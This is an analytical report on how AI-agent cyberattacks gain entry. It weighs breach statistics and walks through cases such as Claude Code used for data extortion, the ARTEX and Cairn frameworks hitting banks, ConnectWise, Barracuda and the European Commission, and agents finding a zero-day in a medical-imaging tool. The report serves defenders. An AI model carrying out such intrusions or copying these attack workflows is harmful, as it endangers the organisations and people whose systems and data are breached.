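# Ordinary Security Failures and Novel Exploits in Cyberattacks by AI Agents

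## What are a misconfiguration, a known flaw and a novel exploit?

In a cyberattack by an AI agent, a language model breaks into computer systems by planning and using software tools over many steps, with little human direction. An agent can get in the way human intruders often do, through an unprotected database, a leaked key, a weak password or a missing patch. It can also exploit a software flaw, or a route through a particular network, that nobody had found before. Anyone with a security budget has a practical reason to ask which of these causes most of the near-term harm and which could cause the worst of it, because money and attention given to one cannot go to the other.

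A company that pays specialists to hunt for undiscovered flaws may leave last month's patches uninstalled. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists "limited resources" among the ordinary reasons why patches wait. The backlog has grown since then. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In May of that year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that, for most organisations, patching known flaws and controlling access matter more than focusing on flaws nobody has reported yet, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

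Two later statements from the same agency, a week apart, leave the question open. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. On 1 December it told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had broken through a test network with no planted flaws. It called that result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The statements are compatible because the first describes what attackers have done and the second describes what models can do in a test.

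### Intrusions, patches and agents

An intrusion is a sequence of steps. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, starts the sequence with reconnaissance and the gathering of resources. The next step is *initial access*, when the intruder first gets into the network. The intruder then runs malicious code, secures the foothold, gains higher permissions and works towards a goal such as stealing data or shutting machines down. A foothold may last, for example if the intruder holds a working account, or it may end as soon as somebody changes a password. An intruder who gets in easily can still cause a large loss, because most of the damage comes later in the sequence.

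A *patch* is a change to installed software, and a security patch corrects a flaw in the code. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that patching or upgrading is the only response that removes a flaw completely while keeping the software's functions. The alternatives are to switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the machine, or accept the risk. But installing a patch often requires planned downtime, and the update sometimes breaks something. Testing a patch first reduces the risk of disruption but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Some owners have to wait, because the manufacturer of a safety-critical machine must test and certify each update before anyone installs it.

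A patch also does nothing about a stolen password or a database left open to the internet. Installing one can accidentally change a security setting and create a new weakness. The NCSC advised in May that patching alone will not solve the systemic problems that most organisations have, Computer Weekly reported.

Automated attack tools are much older than AI agents. An ordinary vulnerability scanner checks machines against a list of known weaknesses and reports any signs of them. A person then decides which finding to pursue, tries to exploit it and, if the attempt fails, works out why and tries something else. An AI agent takes over much of that person's work. Its language model reads the output of one tool, picks the next tool, and changes course after an error.

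Attackers already automate intrusions in this way with software that the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". According to Martin's November report, the agency says these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run at scale. It also found that the tools the agents use give a typical attacker no new capability, and that the agents' activity is noisy and so, for now, easy to detect. If so, the frameworks mostly save attackers labour. Agents might do more than that when an attack needs an undiscovered flaw, though. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, relays Anthropic's statement that its model Mythos Preview can find such flaws in code and turn them into working exploits (ways of making a flaw do something useful to an attacker).

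### Five weaknesses in one company

The three terms are easiest to tell apart in a single example. Tarnbrook Haulage is an invented company with a few hundred staff, a customer website, some cloud storage and a service that lets employees log in from home.

A *misconfiguration* is an insecure setup of software that works as designed. For example, a contractor at Tarnbrook switches off the login requirement on a database of delivery records during a move to new servers, and nobody switches it back on. The database is now insecure, even though it has no bug. An over-privileged account is also a misconfiguration, because someone has given it more access than its user needs. An example is an account that lets the clerk who prints labels read the payroll.

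Misconfigurations persist for reasons other than carelessness. In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2010) observe that a system may at times have no known software flaws but always has configuration issues, because many settings trade security against usability. Their example is the number of failed logins a system permits before it locks an account. A limit of one protects best against password guessing, but it also locks out every employee who mistypes once and lets an attacker lock out the whole staff with one wrong guess per account.

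*Credential abuse* is logging in with stolen, leaked, guessed or default passwords, keys or tokens. For example, a Tarnbrook developer publishes code, forgetting that it contains an access key to the cloud storage. An intruder who finds the key can log in with it, and the login looks like the developer's normal activity. MITRE notes that intruders with valid accounts may avoid malicious software to be harder to detect.

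A *known flaw*, also called an n-day, is a software vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch available. For example, the maker of Tarnbrook's remote-login software announces a flaw in March and releases a patch the same day. Installing it would stop dispatch for an afternoon, so Tarnbrook delays the patch, and in May an intruder uses the flaw to get in.

A *zero-day* is a software vulnerability that an attacker exploits before the maker has released a patch. Suppose Tarnbrook had installed every update on time, but the intruder had used a different flaw in the same software, one the maker didn't know about. Tarnbrook would have had no patch to install, though it could still have limited the damage, for instance by isolating the login service from the rest of its network.

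A *novel attack path* is a route through a network that nobody had identified. It may combine ordinary weaknesses, new flaws or both. At Tarnbrook, the label-printing account can read an old backup folder, which contains a forgotten password that still works on the finance server. A reviewer who looked at only one of these facts might rate it as minor, but together they give anyone who controls the company's least important account a way to reach its money.

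A zero-day is new to the software's maker and may work against every customer who runs that software, while a novel path is new to the owner of one network and usually works only there. "Novel path" is also a looser term, because almost any path through a network that nobody has reviewed counts as novel.

### Why a two-way split misleads

Official terms do little to separate ordinary mistakes from clever exploits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) generally counts both software flaws and configuration issues as vulnerabilities, although its glossary entry for *misconfiguration* notes that one NIST programme separates the two. Scarfone and Mell, writing for NIST, use three categories, the third of which is the misuse of a legitimate feature. For example, an email program that displays formatted links lets a fraudster disguise a malicious one. MITRE's single entry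 for attacks on internet-facing systems covers weaknesses that are bugs, temporary glitches or misconfigurations.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use "misconfiguration" most broadly. Their October 2023 list of the ten most common misconfigurations in large organisations includes poor patch management and, according to the fuller list in TechSpot's *US cyberdefense agencies NSA and CISA disclose top 10 security misconfigurations*, poor credential hygiene. Three of Tarnbrook's five weaknesses are misconfigurations by that usage, but only one is by the narrower definition above. Two sources can therefore report very different shares for "misconfiguration" even if they agree on what happened in every incident.

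Known flaws that nobody has patched are the hardest to classify. The intruder does exploit a bug, and someone had to write the exploit, but the bug is still there because of poor upkeep, just as an open database is. In a hypothetical set of 100 break-ins, 45 begin with a misconfiguration or credential abuse, 45 with a known flaw and 10 with a zero-day. Exploits lead by 55 to 45 if the break-ins are sorted by technique, but ordinary failures lead by 90 to 10 if they are sorted by whether the victim could have closed the hole beforehand.

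The second sorting is more useful for deciding what to spend money on, so this report uses it. The *commodity route* is entry through misconfigurations, credential abuse or unpatched known flaws. The *novel route* is entry through zero-days or novel attack paths. Where the data allow, the report gives a separate figure for known flaws, so that readers who would rather count them as exploits can move them to the novel route.

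Whether a bug counts as a zero-day or a known flaw depends on the date. An attack on it belongs to the novel route the day before the patch is released and to the commodity route some time afterwards. Souppaya and Scarfone add that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because more attackers then develop exploits for it. A single bug may therefore account for a few break-ins by the novel route and many more by the commodity route. Sometimes a flaw becomes public days or even months before any patch exists. An attack in that interval counts as a zero-day attack, since the victim had nothing to install. A published flaw in software that its maker has abandoned counts as a known flaw even though no patch will ever come, because the owner can replace the product.

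Attack paths that combine old weaknesses are harder to classify. If an intruder enters Tarnbrook with the label-printing account's default password and then follows the chain to the finance server, the chain is novel even though each weakness in it is ordinary. Anyone who records only the first step will classify the case as credential abuse. The defence is also ordinary, because fixing any one of the weaknesses breaks the chain. The missing knowledge was that the weaknesses connected, and an agent that searches exhaustively could plausibly provide it to an attacker, or to a defender who runs the agent first.

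A few kinds of entry fall outside both routes. Phishing, in which an attacker deceives someone by message, counts as credential abuse when it yields a password, but a malicious attachment that an employee opens fits none of the five terms. Tampering with a supplier's product before it reaches the customer doesn't fit any of them either.

### Three meanings of "main route"

Even with the categories settled, "the main route" can mean the one behind most break-ins, most of the total loss, or the worst single event. A haulage company deciding what to fix mostly needs to know what causes most break-ins. An insurer or a finance ministry cares about the total loss, and a power grid operator has to care about the worst single event.

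They can differ. In the same 100 invented break-ins, the 90 commodity cases might cost an average of £200,000 each. Nine of the ten novel cases might cost £100,000 each, while the tenth closes a port for a week.

| Invented example | Break-ins | Total loss | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity route | 90 | £18 million | £1 million |
| Novel route | 10 | £12.9 million | £12 million |

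The commodity route leads on the first two measures here, and the novel route leads on the third. If the port closure had cost £20 million, the novel total would have been £20.9 million, and that one event would have put the novel route ahead on the second measure too. A single event can change a ranking by total loss whenever a few very large losses make up most of the sum.

The definitions don't imply that novel exploits cause the worst attacks. Scarfone and Mell score how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness separately from what the attacker gains, and the two need not go together. The gain can range from a look at an unimportant file to complete control of a system. A leaked password for the right account could let an attacker close the port just as well as a zero-day could. Worrying more about zero-days therefore requires some other reason, such as how many organisations one flaw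 can expose at once or how little a careful victim can do in advance.

The evidence is also weaker for each successive meaning. Incident counts are fairly direct evidence for the first. The second requires knowing what each break-in cost, and many victims never publish a figure. Past incidents are a weak guide to the third, since the worst event may be of a kind that has not happened yet.

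## How do break-ins begin, according to breach statistics?

Software flaws were the most common way into a network in two large collections of breach records from 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, gets its records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Attackers began by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This was the most common first step for the first time in the report's 19 editions. Credential abuse, the previous leader, fell to 13%. Phishing accounted for 16% and *pretexting* for 6%. In pretexting, an attacker talks someone into giving access, often by phone.

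*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that responds to break-ins at its clients' request. Exploits were the most common way in there too, at 32%, for the sixth year running. IBM's X-Force security team has put the share higher, at 40%.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
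| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (email only in the second column) | 16% | 6% |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% |
| Access obtained from an earlier intruder | no separate figure | 10% |

The remaining cases in Mandiant's count began with compromised websites (8%), insiders (6%), third parties such as suppliers (5%) or something else (13%).

### Why the counts differ

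The near match between 31% and 32% is partly a coincidence, because the two organisations see different victims. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon analysed but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Exploitation's share also varies by industry. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), exploitation starts 38% of breaches in manufacturing but only 20% in healthcare, so a sample with more hospitals and fewer factories would have produced a lower overall figure. In finance, exploitation starts 22% of breaches, just ahead of phishing at 20%.

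Verizon also changed its data collection for this edition, gathering more cases in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. A campaign that uses one flaw against many companies can add many near-identical breaches to the dataset, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% may come from the change in collection. The stated margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, not this kind of bias.

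Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but about a third of that drop comes from a change in classification. Verizon added pretexting to its list of first steps this year and moved some cases there that it would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%.

Both organisations also calculate their shares only from cases where they could identify the entry point. If investigators look into 100 break-ins, identify the entry point in 60 and find an exploit in 19 of those, exploits have a share of 32%, although investigators have confirmed them in only 19% of the break-ins. A login with a valid password looks like normal activity, so credential abuse may well be more common among the 40 unexplained cases than among the 60 explained ones.

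The first step that investigators identify in a break-in may depend on an earlier one. Mandiant typically uses "stolen credentials" when the earliest sign is an intruder logging in with a valid account. The intruder may have bought the password, found it in a leaked database or taken it from an infected laptop months before. "Prior compromise" is even less specific about technique, since it means that one group got in by an unspecified method and another then used the access. It accounted for 30% of ransomware cases in 2025, double the share of the year before, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

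Brokers sell this access. Verizon found that they typically charged around $700 for an ordinary account on a victim's network and around $1,300 for an administrator's. It also found that, among ransomware victims with a known credential leak in the year before the attack, half had one in the last 95 days. Many victims would have had a leak in that period by chance, so the timing is not strong evidence that the leaks led to the attacks. Small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, or one about every 52 days if spread evenly.

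The ranking also depends on whether one counts first steps or whole intrusions. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of Verizon's breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%. Exploitation was the first step in 31% and occurred at some stage in 32%, though the bases differ slightly. Many intruders who enter through a software flaw evidently use somebody's password once they are inside. In the more complex intrusions, which make up 60% of the breaches, exploits and stolen credentials each appeared in 39% of cases. A company that fixed every software flaw but ignored its passwords, or did the reverse, would still be exposed to a large share of these attacks.

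These percentages don't measure how likely a particular company is to suffer a given kind of attack. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to the Verizon report, points out that a breach reaches the dataset only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor had access to the record. A company may block password-guessing every day and still lose its data to an exploit, and only the exploit could appear in the figures.

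### Known flaws and zero-days in the same figure

Exploits now lead both counts, but "exploitation" in these figures combines known flaws that the victim had not patched with zero-days that nobody could have patched. The lead therefore doesn't show that new and clever attacks have overtaken ordinary negligence. Mandiant counts an exploit if the flaw has a CVE identifier, its number in the public register of vulnerabilities. A zero-day also gets a number once somebody discloses it, so an investigator who writes up a July attack in December will use that number even if the flaw was unknown in July.

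Even if every exploit in Verizon's count had been a zero-day, zero-days would have started fewer breaches (31%) than credential abuse, phishing and pretexting together (35%). In Mandiant's count, the corresponding three categories total 26%, so zero-days would outnumber them only if more than four-fifths of all exploits were zero-days. The comparison is rough, because phishing with a malicious attachment belongs to neither the commodity nor the novel route.

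The best public figure on zero-days, flaws that attackers use before public disclosure, measures their share of exploited flaws rather than of break-ins. It is based on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (*KEV*) catalogue. Verizon's chronology of 2025 reports an unnamed analyst's finding that attackers had used 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure, which makes zero-days a sizeable minority. CISA added 15 zero-days to the catalogue in May 2025 alone.

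Multiplying 29% by 31% does not show that 9% of breaches begin with a zero-day, because the 29% is a share of exploited flaws, not of break-ins. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws in a year, 29 of them before disclosure. If each of the 29 leads to two break-ins before disclosure, and each of the 100 leads to 20 afterwards, the early attacks account for 58 of 2,058 break-ins, or about 3%. If attackers instead use one of the 29 to break into 1,000 companies before disclosure, the early attacks account for about 35% of break-ins, even though the share of flaws exploited before disclosure is still 29%.

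Much attack traffic targets old flaws. Of the 1,526 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in February 2026, 991 showed some exploitation during the previous twelve months, and Verizon classed nearly half of those as under persistent attack, with activity on 96% of days on average. Four-fifths of this persistent group were publicly registered before 2024, so the targets had roughly two years' warning or more. Some brokers also still offered access through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two well-known sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server, mostly two to three years after disclosure. However, the traffic figures record attempts, and an attacker's software may try an old flaw against thousands of machines whose owners fixed it long ago.

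The strongest evidence in the breach data for novel exploits comes from Mandiant, which investigates actual break-ins by examining the victims' systems. The three flaws it found most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP and Oracle and in Microsoft's document-sharing server SharePoint. All three products face the internet and hold valuable company records.

But even a top-ranked flaw may account for few cases. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025, a small program that downloads further malicious code, appeared in only about 3% of investigations. A suspected criminal group installed it through the Oracle flaw. Exploits began 32% of the cases with a known entry point, so a large share of exploit cases could involve many other flaws, each used against a handful of victims. The ranking doesn't show how many of those flaws were new.

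Attackers also exploited the same flaws first as zero-days and then, within months, as known flaws. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch came out in April 2025, and Mandiant's parent company tracked six more that used it afterwards. For SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before the July patches and three more after them. In total, at least six groups used a zero-day and nine more used a known flaw. These are counts of attackers, though, and one group can hit one company or hundreds.

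The data suggest that break-ins in 2025 began more often with ordinary security failures than with novel exploits, but they don't show how much more often. All credential abuse counts as an ordinary failure, and known flaws probably account for much of the exploitation figure. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also attributes the rise of exploits to slow patching, since the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. If break-ins are sorted by technique instead, exploits were the most common first step.

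### Where misconfigurations go

Misconfigurations hardly appear in these rankings because of how breaches are classified. Verizon counts them under "Error", together with mistakes such as sending a document to the wrong person. Its chart of first steps leaves out breaches that involve errors, as well as those in which insiders misused their access. A breach of a customer database that somebody put online without access controls is therefore not ranked alongside exploits and stolen passwords.

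Such breaches are fairly common. Verizon counted 1,750 under its pattern for miscellaneous errors, about 8% of the total, and misconfiguration was one of the three most frequent mistakes. Security researchers discover most of the exposed data stores and try to warn the owners, but no one knows how often a thief has already copied the data. The open delivery database at Tarnbrook Haulage, the invented company in the previous section, might have entered the statistics as an error if a researcher had found it, but a thief who copied it quietly might have left no record.

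Perhaps more often, a misconfiguration allows another technique to work. Suppose an intruder has bought a Tarnbrook administrator's password. The login succeeds because nobody switched on multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. An investigator will probably record this as credential abuse, although a change of settings would have stopped the attack. In one set of cloud data that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without MFA on a service that rents out computing infrastructure. Verizon also traces many of 2025's publicised breaches at cloud suppliers to missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed.

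Mandiant's list of entry points has no category for misconfiguration. Its "stolen credentials" category includes passwords and keys that attackers collected from databases or code repositories left exposed by accident. A password leaked from a misconfigured database would therefore go there, as would the access key that Tarnbrook's developer published. Mandiant puts password guessing under "other", but this report counts it as credential abuse, so the 9% for stolen credentials is a low estimate of credential abuse.

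Breach counts leave out some insecure machines because attackers use them to attack other organisations. Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 obsolete wireless modems whose management page was open to the internet in mid-2025. Devices of this type often have default passwords or known flaws, and attackers use them as relays to hide the source of their attacks. The modem's owner may lose no data and so never count as the victim of a breach. The final victim's record will show the technique the attacker used against that victim.

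Misconfiguration's small share in the headline figures is therefore not evidence that attackers seldom benefit from it. Finding out how often they do would require counting every condition that each intrusion depended on. A single break-in could then count under a missing patch, an excessive permission and a stolen password, and the shares would add up to well over 100%.

### What data from 2025 can show about AI

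Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Criminals and state-backed groups did use language models, especially in the early stages of an attack, but the company attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Its investigators are experienced, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they mostly see what happened on the victim's network. An exploit written by a model may leave the same traces as one written by a person, so AI could have played a larger part than they could detect.

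Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which supplied data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. When these users sought help getting into a network, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet the breach records showed barely any growth in phishing as the first step of a break-in. AI may have made phishing messages easier to write without making them much more successful against organisations.

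Most of the help concerned familiar methods. Verizon compared the techniques with MITRE's catalogue and counted how many known malicious programs already used each one. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. This is good evidence that the users were mostly automating established methods, but much weaker evidence about zero-days, because the catalogue sorts attacks by method, not by the age of the flaw. Exploiting an internet-facing server is a common technique whether the flaw is three years old or unknown to the software's maker. The sample also includes only people one company caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

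None of this evidence covers the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. Verizon's breach records stop at the end of October 2025 and Mandiant's at the end of December. Verizon's press release for its report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), acknowledges that the data predate the latest frontier models. The next edition will help only a little, because Verizon's collection year always ends on 31 October. The 2027 report will probably cover the first weeks of autumn 2026 but not November.

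## What have attackers using AI agents exploited so far?

In the cases where investigators have published how attackers using AI agents got in, the attackers mostly relied on passwords, keys and exposed systems that someone could have secured beforehand. The clearest exception is a pair of break-ins at universities in East Asia, where the agents found and used a flaw that had no patch. For several of the best-known attacks, including the one on the European Commission, the public accounts don't identify any weakness that the attackers exploited.

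### The first campaigns

Anthropic published the first detailed accounts. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerabilities, collected passwords inside the victims' networks and helped decide which data to steal. The criminal therefore probably got in through ordinary security failures, although Anthropic did not say how each victim was breached.

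The agents in Anthropic's November 2025 report worked more independently. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decisions per campaign. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Its agents also looked for flaws in the targets' systems and wrote exploits for them, but Anthropic didn't name the flaws, so outsiders can't tell which were already known. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

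Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewall software itself. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the work and write tools, so the AI was closer to an assistant than to an agent working alone. The attacker tended to abandon well-protected networks for easier ones.

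One further campaign is harder to classify as an ordinary failure or a novel exploit. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents guessed passwords and took over 85 accounts without a person testing each one, but that the breaches came from flaws in the victims' servers that standard testing from outside could have found. If a victim wrote the faulty software itself, the flaw would have no public vulnerability number and no patch to install, so it would be a zero-day on a strict reading of the definition.

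### How ARTEX spread

From the summer of 2026, attackers could download much of this tooling ready-made in ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) explains that a "planner" agent decides on the next step, and "worker" agents run common testing tools and add their findings to a shared map of the target. Kjoelen works for the security company Barracuda, which ARTEX users later attacked.

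Sources disagree on whether ARTEX was released in July (Kjoelen) or August (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Either way, criminals and state-backed groups were using it within weeks. The FBI traces malicious campaigns back to August, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). Attackers had already adopted other security testing tools, notably Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, but Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, finds that they adopted ARTEX much faster.

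On 8 October, ARTEX's developer announced that people had misused the tool and that there would be no further public versions. The code was removed from GitHub, but many people already had copies. Greig reported that the FBI found ARTEX still spreading through modified versions, archives and a commercial edition.

The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, and the FBI expects the true number of installations to be much higher, since many sit behind firewalls. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports a larger count of 8,427 exposed consoles in data from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. This count covers almost six months, so it may include consoles that had long gone offline, and perhaps some that changed address and were counted twice. The counts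 are good evidence that withdrawing the code didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but they don't measure the number of attackers, because researchers and authorised testers run it too.

ARTEX works with almost any language model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. When the FBI analysed installations controlled by attackers, it found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the bureau, attackers use these models because they are capable enough and fairly cheap, and have few visible safeguards against this kind of work. The recorded ARTEX attacks therefore largely show what people do with cheap models. A stronger model in the same framework might find weaknesses that these missed.

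The warnings broadened through the autumn. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance for defenders on 30 October, two weeks before the FBI's alert on ARTEX of 13 November. On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. Microsoft found the groups using it to speed up work they already did: mapping networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

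CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), listed Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as well as ARTEX. It reported "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI issued a public notice about the whole class of tools on 5 December. The bureau dates these wider campaigns to at least October, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

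People still direct most of this activity, though they no longer have to choose every step. Operators choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup, and Kjoelen notes that a person typically steers at key moments.

### Banks in South Korea and Japan

The first ARTEX campaign to attract wide attention targeted South Korean financial institutions. An attacker broke into several of them between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the attacks affected at least five lenders and exposed customers' personal information. The security company CrowdStrike found part of the attacker's infrastructure and confirmed that data had been stolen (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses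 AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). It suspected that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and found that they had combined ARTEX with the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

The published descriptions of the weakness are vague. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) reports that a CrowdStrike executive blamed weak security for letting the hacker in. This suggests an ordinary security failure rather than a novel exploit. But "weak security" could mean a missing patch, a guessable password or an open system, and the assessment comes from a company that sells protection against all three.

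Even less is public about the attacks in Japan. Greig links ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions and describes a national scandal, but doesn't name any weakness the attackers exploited. These cases therefore can't count as evidence of either ordinary security failures or novel exploits.

### ConnectWise

The attack on ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, is better documented. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state and that had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. The group first tried *password spraying*, or trying likely passwords across many accounts. Over four days ending on 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko,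 2026). Account lockouts made up nearly 98% of the activity.

The next day Storm-0940 attacked ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group used stolen credentials this time. Customers had already given the backup application access to their systems, so anyone with its credentials could use that access. The agents reached more than 2,250 *tenants*, the separate cloud environments of individual customers. In some of them, the agents changed privileged accounts and set up a way to get back in. Microsoft didn't publish the number of compromised customers and cautioned that a successful login doesn't prove that anyone took data.

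ConnectWise reported unauthorised application identities on 17 October and suspended Cloud Backup. According to Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026), the service was running again on 28 October. How independently the agents worked is less certain than the headlines suggest. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, which also had data on the attack, describes a human operator steering scripted tools. Huntress considers this consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent.

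The attack used stolen credentials, so it counts as an ordinary security failure, but a ConnectWise customer could have done little to prevent the theft of its supplier's credentials. The customer could have limited the damage by giving the backup application fewer permissions, if the service allowed it. Microsoft stressed how much access a highly privileged outside application can open up.

### The European Commission

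The European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October but confirmed it only on 19 November, after press reports. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool. POLITICO had reported that the EU's own cybersecurity team identified the tool as ARTEX (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, and knew of no ransom demand. The investigation was still open, and the Commission had not disclosed how the attackers got in. Two earlier incidents in 2026 had involved the Commission's cloud systems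 and software from the company Ivanti, but officials had not linked either to this one.

### One forgotten key at Barracuda

Barracuda published a much fuller account of its break-in. It had given a cloud access key to a contractor, an AI company, and had not cancelled the key when the work ended. In October somebody broke into the contractor's systems and apparently found the key there. On 1 November an intruder used it to enter Barracuda's cloud environment, so the first step was credential abuse and did not involve a zero-day.

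The rest of the intrusion followed a chain of weaknesses like the one at Tarnbrook Haulage, the invented company from the first section. The intruder used each secret it found to reach the next system, moving from cloud accounts to a data analytics system, then to source code, and finally to the machines that run the victim's software. It touched about ten cloud accounts in roughly 44 hours. Kjoelen matched its machine-style labels, the order of its work and its search routines to ARTEX. Many groups use that tool, so the match doesn't show who the attacker was.

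The intruder searched for cryptocurrency, which those servers didn't hold, and for credentials of every kind. The secrets it could access included keys to AI services. According to Greig, Amazon has found several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal such keys, then using the stolen keys to run the AI that searches for more. An organisation that leaves an AI key exposed may therefore be paying for attacks on others.

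### A zero-day at two universities

Amazon obtained the best public evidence of agents using a zero-day because an attacker had made a basic security mistake. On 10 September 2026 its investigators found a server running Cairn, another open-source framework, with no login requirement. They could read both the operator's instructions and the agents' output, whereas most investigators have to reconstruct an attack from traces on the victim's machines.

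Prokerala's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the records covered about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. The operator supplied addresses and a goal, and the agents chose the steps. Many of their attempts used ordinary methods and failed. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and included an unsuccessful effort to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that had been public since 2021. Greig's *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026) reports that in another attempt, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations.

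The only success came through MONAI Label (named in *Amazon*, Kovacs 2026), an open-source tool for annotating medical images. The agents found a *path traversal* flaw in it, a common bug that lets an outsider reach files beyond the permitted folder. They went from studying the application's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The attacker then used the same flaw to break into a second university.

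Amazon has high confidence that this was a zero-day, because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw. Somebody else may have known about it privately, but the universities would still have had no patch to install. Amazon is only moderately confident of the link to China, which rests partly on the language of the instructions and the time zone. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MONAI Label's maintainers fixed the flaw after Amazon contacted them, and that CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. An attack on an unpatched copy therefore now belongs to the commodity route.

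Restricting access to the application, an ordinary precaution, might still have protected the universities. The agents could reach the application from outside. If its users didn't need outside access, blocking it would have stopped this attack without anyone needing to know about the flaw.

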